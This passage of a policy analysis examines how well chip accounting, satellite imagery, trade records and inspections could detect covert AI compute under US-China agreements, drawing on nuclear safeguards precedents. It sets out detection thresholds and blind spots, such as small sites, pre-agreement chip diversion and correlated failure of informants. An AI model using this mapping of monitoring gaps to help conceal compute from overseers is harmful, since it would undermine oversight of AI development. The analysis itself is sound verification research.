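This problem gets worse as the stock of chips grows. With a stock of 45 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error is 2.25 million. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell sixfold in 2026, in line with Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the capability somebody could hide within the same percentage error would grow more than tenfold in a year.

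Koopmanschap and Barten's bound on hidden clusters has the same weakness, because it takes the total of 20.2 million as given. If the true total were 5% higher and all the extra chips were hidden, the unaccounted stock would be two million instead of one. A monitor also can't use the traced chips as an independent check on the total, because Epoch mostly calculates each large owner's Nvidia chips as a share of Nvidia's estimated sales. An error in the sales estimate therefore carries over to those owners' figures.

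Narrower accounts, such as records of trade between two countries, can reveal gaps too small to show up in a world total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $35,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 in a server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 90,000 chips, less than half a percent of the world's stock. The comparison worked because China recorded the shipments, but a government running a secret project could avoid recording them.

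### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long faced the problem of small errors in large stocks. For each facility and period it works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured plutonium would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were lost. It rarely is, because plants handle plutonium as liquids, powders and scrap, which are hard to measure exactly, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore have to decide whether a gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

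Nuclear inspectors compare the gap between recorded and measured material with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). They usually aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a loss of that size, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. As with training runs, a 95% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a loss of 3.3 standard deviations of the measurement error (twice 1.645).

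In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, could lose many significant quantities (8 kilograms of plutonium each) within its measurement error. For example, suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. The smallest loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. To detect the loss of one significant quantity that reliably, they would need a standard deviation of about 0.03%.

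Better measurement alone could not close a gap that wide, so the IAEA also monitors the material directly. It seals containers, points cameras at the places where plutonium could leave and sends inspectors to watch large plants at work. The accounts might not show that somebody had taken 8 kilograms, but that person would still have to get the plutonium past the seals and cameras.

The IAEA uses public information mainly to cross-check what countries declare. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. One of these tools is a database of news, company announcements and scientific papers, which IAEA analysts use in their yearly reviews of each country. Krawec considers an AI version highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Nuclear facilities must also file an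 itemised list of their material. The AI counterpart would be a confidential inventory of every chip and server in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

If such a body existed, its inspectors could account for chips more easily than for plutonium. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without measurement error and notice when an owner presents the same chip twice. In this respect they are more like a reactor's fuel assemblies, which inspectors count and identify one by one. Most of the uncertainty in today's chip totals comes from outsiders having to convert dollar figures into chip counts. That uncertainty would largely disappear if Nvidia, Broadcom and the packaging plants handed over their shipping records.

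Inspectors with those records could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. They would draw serial numbers from the manufacturers' lists and ask the registered owners to produce the chips. If 5% of all chips were missing, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.5% were missing, the sample would have to be about 600 for the same chance. Inspectors would have to follow up each missing chip, since some would be missing for innocent reasons, such as breakage or poor record-keeping. But with access, a few hundred checks could detect a shortfall that no revenue model could. Technology that reports a chip's location might allow some of these checks to happen remotely. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see this technology as a good way to detect smuggling.

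Other differences make chips harder to control. The physics of a bomb determines the significant quantity of plutonium, but chips have no fixed significant quantity because the number needed depends on the time available and on training methods. A developer can also use chips that never leave their declared building to break a limit on training. A system modeled on plutonium accounting would not detect this, because plutonium accounting is designed to detect removal.

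Serial numbers also help less with chips sold before an agreement begins. Manufacturers can list what they shipped, but many chips passed through server assemblers and small cloud companies before reaching their current owners, and each of those companies would have to declare where it sent them. Epoch AI expects AI chips to last between three and six years, so chips that an owner kept out of the first declaration could remain useful for most of that time.

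## Finding data centres from satellite images and public records

Undeclared chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. At the largest sites this infrastructure is visible from orbit, so satellite images might reveal what sales records cannot. Outsiders can often estimate the power of a known data centre to within a factor of about 1.5. Finding an unannounced data centre is much harder, and there is little evidence on how often such searches would succeed.

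### Measuring a known site

Epoch AI's method starts from heat. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and modern AI data centres produce so much that most have cooling equipment outside, around the building or on its roof. Images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less show the individual fans. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, measures them, and estimates their capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates

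IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The equipment overhead is about 1.74 for a recent Nvidia system. It covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the AI servers, plus the other computing equipment in the building. Images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

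Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allows an unusually clean check of the cooling model. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model uses these figures to calculate a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW using standard conversions.

Most estimates are less certain. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch had for comparison, although Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Epoch's wider analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors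 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the estimates are within a factor of about 1.5, half the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for its best estimates of training compute.

Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range further. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's power, some from direct reports and others based on the cooling equipment or the chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

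Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A misreading that only doubled an estimate might have gone unnoticed, and it would have affected every site with the same equipment. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

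The type of chip is another source of error. Epoch AI's catalogue and its page *Google Omaha* show how much sites differ in computing capacity per megawatt.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
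| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third most computing capacity. An observer who knew its power exactly but assumed it had the same chips as Abilene would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 1.6. Replacing old chips with new ones also adds capacity that is barely visible in the cooling equipment. Epoch AI projects that Omaha's computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, while its power will grow only 1.7-fold.

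If uncertainty about the chips adds an independent error factor of 1.5 to the error in power, the combined error factor is about 1.8. A monitor that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for sites exactly at a capacity cap would then have a 95% chance of catching a site with a little over three times the capped capacity. Under the speed cap in ControlAI's plan, which is equal to about 10,000 H100s, such a site would have the equivalent of about 33,000. For training runs, the corresponding figure was nine times the cap, even with Epoch's best grade of estimate.

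### Checking what owners announce

Images can also test an owner's statements about a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company also first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

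The study's other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. The local utility had stated that one substation would supply 150 MW, and a later image showed a third substation of about the same size. An analyst could infer that it would supply another 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement.

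Aerial photographs of the same site in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15, which the study calls a clear breach of xAI's permits. After complaints from the public, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. A treaty monitor would hope to do something similar, but this case was easy because the permit set a number and the turbines, unlike chips, stood outdoors where they could be counted from the air.

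Images also do not show who is using the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative". When a developer rents computing capacity, it and the owner often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret.

An observer cannot tell from the outside whether a data centre's chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI says that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their full power on average, because of idle time and maintenance, and a site drawing that much could be doing either. At 40% utilisation, the chips in Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

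### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Epoch AI's researchers usually start looking for a data centre after finding a lead in a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or someone else's database. They rarely find one by scanning satellite images of a whole country. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the area for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

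The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". New images are harder for the public to get than old ones, and a finished data centre changes little from month to month. The study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and look like their neighbours. In Ajman, a satellite image from May 2024 showed the construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project, but nothing in the image identified the site as a future data centre.

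Searching a whole country is also expensive. According to the study, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one pass would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. A government could afford that, and could save money by leaving out deserts and mountains, but it is far too much for a typical research group. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 metres across. A building of 2,000 square metres, enough for about 10,000 H100s, would cover about 20 pixels. Such images may show land clearing and a new roof, but they are not detailed enough to count cooling fans.

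Public records can be a cheaper way to search. In the United States, companies normally need an air-quality permit for a data centre's backup diesel generators, and many local governments post permits online. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the commercial tracker Cleanview, describes finding those projects without a downloadable public list, even though developers often use opaque holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Other countries publish much less, and a government building a secret site would not post its permit online.

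Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much these methods can find when owners aren't trying very hard to hide their data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 the catalogue covered about 15% of the AI compute that chip manufacturers had delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same figure. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in early August 2026 and 96 by late November, when their combined IT power was 15.1 gigawatts. On 3 December, Epoch estimated that these sites covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

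The share has thus roughly tripled in a year. Part of the remainder is missing because Epoch chooses to look mostly for large sites that began operating in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States. But even at the top of the interval, a fifth of the world's capacity has no known location, which is more than nine million H100-equivalents if the world stock is about 45 million.

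Epoch's researchers depend heavily on companies and local governments to mention a project, so they are much more likely to find a data centre that its owner has advertised than one its owner wants to keep secret. Epoch's coverage of 46% therefore does not mean that it would have a 46% chance of finding a covert site.

### Clymer's classifier

In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a program that examines satellite images and classifies buildings as data centres or not, without needing a tip about where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

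This result is the main evidence for the claim that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis, and they don't report how many large sites the test included or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. Without those numbers, we can infer little from a perfect score about how a search would perform in practice.

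If the program's true detection rate is p, its chance of finding all n sites in a test is p^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If the test included 10 large sites and the program found them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. With 30 sites, the rate could be as low as 90%, and a perfect score would establish a rate of 99% only with about 300. The detection rate for sites below 10 MW is just as uncertain. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time, so Clymer's result shows that small sites are harder to find, but not that finding them is impossible.

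Even in a larger test, researchers could only try a program on data centres that somebody has already located, and hidden ones may look different. Epoch AI's benchmark method for estimating training compute had the same weakness.

False positives matter even more in a national search, because nearly all of a country's buildings are not data centres. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and ten undeclared AI data centres above 10 MW, and the program finds all ten. Even a false-positive rate that would seem tiny in most other uses could produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

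| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

These rates are illustrative and were not measured on Clymer's program. To show with 95% confidence that the program's rate is no higher than 0.001%, the lowest of these, a researcher would have to run it on about 300,000 ordinary buildings without a single mistake.

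A thousand false alarms would be tolerable if an analyst could dismiss most of them by looking at a sharper image. At an hour each, checking them would take one person about six months. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which used satellite images to map the world's commercial solar plants and onshore wind turbines, needed a separate model to filter out false positives. It reports that such filtering takes a lot of labour, even though solar plants and wind turbines are distinctive and nobody is trying to hide them.

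### The candidates that remain

Even if an analyst ruled out every warehouse and hospital, most of the remaining data centres might have nothing to do with AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from the rest.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW (a 70% interval). Pilz and Heim considered this a likely undercount because it missed many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, along with 60 "intelligent computing centres" and 14 national supercomputing centres. The Chinese figures probably use a different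 definition of large. Even so, an outsider looking for one secret AI site in China would have several hundred plausible buildings to check.

Other evidence can shorten the list. Scher and Thiergart suggest infrared images, since a data centre runs and cools its chips around the clock, which may keep the building's temperature within a narrow range. Electricity records could reveal a steady load of 10 MW, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A monitor would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and a state with something to hide could refuse.

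Declarations would help more than any of these. If China gave a monitor a list of its data centres, any large data centre missing from the list would be suspicious, and inspectors could visit those few. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect satellite and infrared images to be especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Without the list or the right to visit, the monitor would know of several hundred large data centres but not which of them broke the agreement.

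### Where detection breaks down

The smaller a data centre is, the more its cooling equipment looks like that of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment at three sizes of data centre. The last column gives the training compute each could perform in a year at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Other places with similar equipment | Training compute in a year |
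|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to find below that. A site of that size stands out because it has more cooling equipment than a building its size would normally need. It takes up only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents this mismatch mostly disappears, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre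 container.

Satellite images are therefore much more useful for checking some draft agreements than others. Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year takes nearly 80,000 H100s, well above the minimum size at which satellites work on unconcealed sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 10,000 H100s for ten months, which is right around that minimum. Satellites can't check MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP, since 1,000 H100s can reach that total in a month and 100 can reach it in ten months.

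The limit of detection depends on a site's power use rather than its computing capacity, because heat makes a building stand out. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so more capacity can go undetected. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site where 16 MW supports about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so 10 MW of the same hardware would support 12,500. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would support about 23,000. An observer who could spot every site above 10 MW could then miss clusters with more than twice the 10,000 H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, even without better training methods.

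All of this assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden state facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In a year, 100,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any of the draft agreements would allow. Satellite images with no sign of a hidden data centre therefore could not show that a determined state was complying with even the most permissive agreement.

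Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their range for concealed sites is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the open literature, and whistleblowers could expose a site that satellites would miss. Vibration sensors might confirm a suspected underground facility, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are little help in deciding where to look.

These limits are one reason to track chips instead of buildings. MIRI recommends tracking chips first, because many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain has only a few points to monitor. If every new chip went into a monitored facility from the day an agreement began, inspectors looking for hidden sites would only have to find chips made before that day. But a state that intended to cheat could hide chips during the negotiations.

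## A covert national project under a US-China agreement

A state that planned to break an agreement could start setting chips aside before it took effect. The fullest public attempt to estimate how many is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with a supplement on covert AI projects. The supplement estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of it. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

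That many chips could exceed every limit in the draft agreements. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in two days and 10^27 in less than three weeks.

### The assumed agreement

The scenario's policy, Plan A, is the proposal that backslashN thought the Claude disclosure had undermined. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) released *AI 2040*, they stressed that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they delay its arrival from 2030 to 2040.

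In the forum discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the authors told a critic that the deal amounts to research transparency plus "mutually assured compute destruction", with governments settling everything else case by case. The latter means that each side keeps its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a country that openly abandons the deal expects to lose them. The threat doesn't cover hidden chips, because a country can't destroy a data centre it hasn't found.

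Published research could also help a covert project. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains that under Plan A, companies may develop new algorithms as long as they publish them, and a body called the Consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones almost at once. Plan A acknowledges this risk. It calls for declared developers to improve their models mainly by adding compute, while regulation slows the development of better algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

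### How the estimate is built

The range from 0.1% to 1.4% applies only if the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently and China is competent at diverting chips. Both conditions are matters of judgement, as is the meaning of "unambiguous". A project could leave many suspicious signs and still count as undetected in this estimate, as long as none of them was conclusive.

Past chip smuggling suggests that Plan A's 80% interval may be too low. The published range for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5% to 8% of the world stock at the end of 2025. Even the low end is above the interval. However, the United States was not enforcing anything as strict as Plan A in those years, and the smuggling left enough evidence for outsiders to write about it.

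Converting the percentages into chips requires a forecast of the world stock. One author put it at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, somewhat below the 260 million implied by Epoch AI's recent growth trend. With 200 million chips, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. A median of 1.5 million would be 0.75% of that stock, which is rather high in the interval on a logarithmic scale. If the median is instead in the middle of the interval on that scale, at 0.37%, the stock would have to be about 400 million, which is plausible for a deal that takes full effect a year later.

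Expressed as a 90% interval, the range has an error factor of about 5.4, which falls between Epoch AI's Confident and Likely grades. But those grades describe estimates of past training runs. The Plan A estimate is a forecast of how well two governments will perform against each other, and nobody has a set of past cases to test it against.

The next step is to estimate how fast a covert project could progress with its hidden chips. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today.

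In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044 and asked why it needed more than ten years to do what the leading companies had been about to do in one. An author replied that compute drives most of the progress and the covert project has very little of it. At the start of 2029, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research, which is 200 times the project's stock.

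The result depends heavily on the project's size, and 500,000 is only a third of the median estimate. Under Larsen's rule, three times the compute would make the project about 2.4 times as fast (6^0.48). Work that takes 14 years from 2030 would then take about six, and the covert project would finish around 2036, four years before the declared developers. This calculation is rough because it applies one rule to the whole period and ignores changes in how much published research the project can use. Still, it suggests that the reassuring date of 2044 assumes a project smaller than the median estimate.

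### Finding the project later

Plan A doesn't rely on catching the diversion at the start. In its scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because by then they have better technology, including lie detectors and ways to inspect AI work without exposing its secrets. One author thinks somebody would very likely discover a project of this size even without this technology, but is less sure of that.

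A slow project gives investigators more time to discover it. If the chance of discovery is p in each year, the chance of discovery within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the two durations above, with illustrative values of p.

| Chance of discovery each year | Within 6 years | Within 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 51% |
| 10% | 47% | 77% |
| 20% | 74% | 96% |

To have a 90% chance of finding the project before it finishes, investigators would need a 15% chance of detecting it each year if it took 14 years, but 32% if it took six. Limiting hidden compute therefore slows the project and gives investigators more time to find it.

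The formula assumes that a project's chance of discovery each year doesn't depend on how long it has stayed secret, which is too optimistic about detection. A project that has stayed secret for five years probably has good security, so its chance of discovery in the sixth year is lower than the average project's was at the start. But new detection technology or a defector could suddenly raise the chance.

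### Combining separate kinds of evidence

A government would not rely on one kind of evidence. Suppose it has three (say satellite images, trade records and an informant), and each has a 50% chance of revealing the project. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss is the product of the separate chances:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Together they would find the project 87.5% of the time. The multiplication is valid only if the sources fail independently, and in practice they often don't. A project with unusually tight security is likely to evade the informant and also leave no trade records.

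Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared cause makes all three sources fail. Each source still succeeds 50% of the time overall, so it must succeed in 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, of the remaining cases. All three miss the project in about 2% of those cases, so the chance that at least one source finds it is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 68%.

| Chance of a shared failure | Three sources at 50% each | Six sources at 50% each |
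|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

If there is a 30% chance that all the sources fail together, doubling their number raises the chance of detection by less than two percentage points. Adding a source that works when the others fail raises that chance much more.

False alarms combine in the same way. If three independent sources each have a 5% false-alarm rate and the government acts on any single alarm, it will wrongly suspect a compliant rival 14% of the time. If it waits for two alarms, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but the chance of detecting a real project falls from 87.5% to 50%. As a compromise, the government could reasonably ask for an inspection after one alarm and make accusations only after two.

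### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, relies on the same idea. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to set out six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone. It focuses on large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
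|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all the compute used | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
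| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations and have a reason to do so | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six. That ranking seems right for a covert national project, because the state being watched controls much of what reaches the public.

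The technical layers are also less useful against undeclared chips than against declared ones, since a network tap records nothing about a chip it isn't connected to. These layers can show that a declared data centre is doing what its owner reported, which would stop a country from running a secret project on declared chips. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would depend more on the last three layers in the table. Those three will be available soon, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

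But whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources all depend on someone who knows about the project and either reveals it or lies about it unconvincingly. If a state kept the number of such people small and chose them for loyalty, all three layers could fail together. Early in an agreement, a monitor looking for hidden chips might therefore have three layers with a shared weakness instead of six independent ones. If each layer had a 50% chance overall of detecting the project, and there was a 30% chance of the shared failure, the monitor would find the project 68% of the time, compared with 98% for six independent layers.

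### What open sources can add

Trade and company records can show that controlled chips are reaching places they shouldn't. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. Kondi also examined who owned a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. Officials can follow up this evidence of diversion, but it doesn't give the total number of diverted chips.

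An estimate of the total in a 2025 report by the think tank CNAS shows how rough such figures are. Researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under American export controls. Where sellers stated their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. Depending on the mix, 132 listings would come to between 53,000 and 158,000 chips, and the researchers settled on around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. They warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice.

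Open sources can also help estimate how much electricity a project of a given size would use. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has up to 286 MW of computing equipment, but its computing capacity is only roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The median covert project would have the capacity of 19 such sites. It would draw about 5,500 MW with equally inefficient chips, but about 1,200 MW with the chips in OpenAI's Abilene data centre. Someone looking for unexplained electricity use would therefore need some idea of which chips the project had.

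The median project, at 1.5 million chips, is fifteen times larger than the biggest single site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. Even so, counting the world's chips wouldn't reveal it, because it would hold less than 1% of a stock of 200 million, and outsiders today cannot trace about 5% of that stock to an owner.

Weak evidence can be valuable when several independent pieces support the same conclusion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a covert project, and then learns something from public records that would be three times as likely if the project existed. The chance rises to 25%. A second independent finding of the same strength raises it to 50%, a third raises it to 75%, and a fifth brings it above 95%. If all five findings came from the same leaked document, they would count as only one, and the chance would be 25%.

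The government could ask for an inspection long before it reached 95%. Baker and colleagues note that a guilty state might refuse, but that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that other members could presume the state was hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A request based on only a vague suspicion from public records would then either settle the question or put the state in clear breach of the agreement.

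One advantage of public evidence over secret intelligence is that anyone can check it. An agency that learned of a project from an informant might be unable to convince other countries without exposing the informant. If the informant also revealed the project's location, a commercial satellite image could help the agency make its case in public. The image would not be independent of the informant's report, but it does not need to be, because its purpose is to persuade others.

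The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

### Disagreement about the risk

One online commenter thought covert projects were less worrying than *AI 2040* suggests. The commenter assumed a stricter agreement, in which the United States and China also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Under that agreement, the commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%, and thought military strikes would very likely follow. The commenter expected neither government to try, because both would know this and would be afraid of AI themselves.

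Another commenter replied that fear of AI does not remove the temptation to cheat. In simple models of two rival states, each gains power by building somewhat more capable AI than would be best for both together. If both think AI is very dangerous, they agree on a lower limit, but each still gains by exceeding it. Some American critics of arms control also expect Beijing to sign an agreement intending to cheat, while American law makes the United States comply. If they are right about Beijing's motive, deterrence depends almost entirely on the chance of detection.

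The first commenter also pointed out that most chips fail after about five years of use. A project that needs 14 years would have to replace its whole stock at least twice, and each replacement would seriously increase the risk of detection. This matters much less for a project that could finish in six years.

Larsen writes that many on the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario, and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". Larsen thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably, and would like to know whether governments or companies could do anything soon to make covert projects much less viable.

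People also disagree about how much harm an undetected project would do. One author argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, because declared developers would have vastly more, but might give it a decisive advantage under a complete halt, when nobody else was making progress. The more relaxed commenter thinks a hidden project would be more dangerous under Plan A than under a halt. Under Plan A the world would fill up with huge data centres and robots, which a more capable AI built in secret could help its owner seize. After a halt, the owner would have to build them in plain view.

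If the author is right, a halt needs much more sensitive monitoring than Plan A does. Monitoring that could reliably find 500,000 hidden chips but not 100,000 might be good enough for Plan A, but under a halt it could miss a project large enough to defeat the agreement.

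## The 150-kiloton nuclear test limit, 1974 to 1990

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is about the energy that 1,000 tons of TNT release.) Each country had to estimate the yield of the other's tests from thousands of kilometres away, and American officials said their own estimates could be off by a factor of two. The treaty was not ratified until 1990. For much of that time the US government said the Soviet Union was probably violating it, but many seismologists thought the American formula for estimating yields was at fault.

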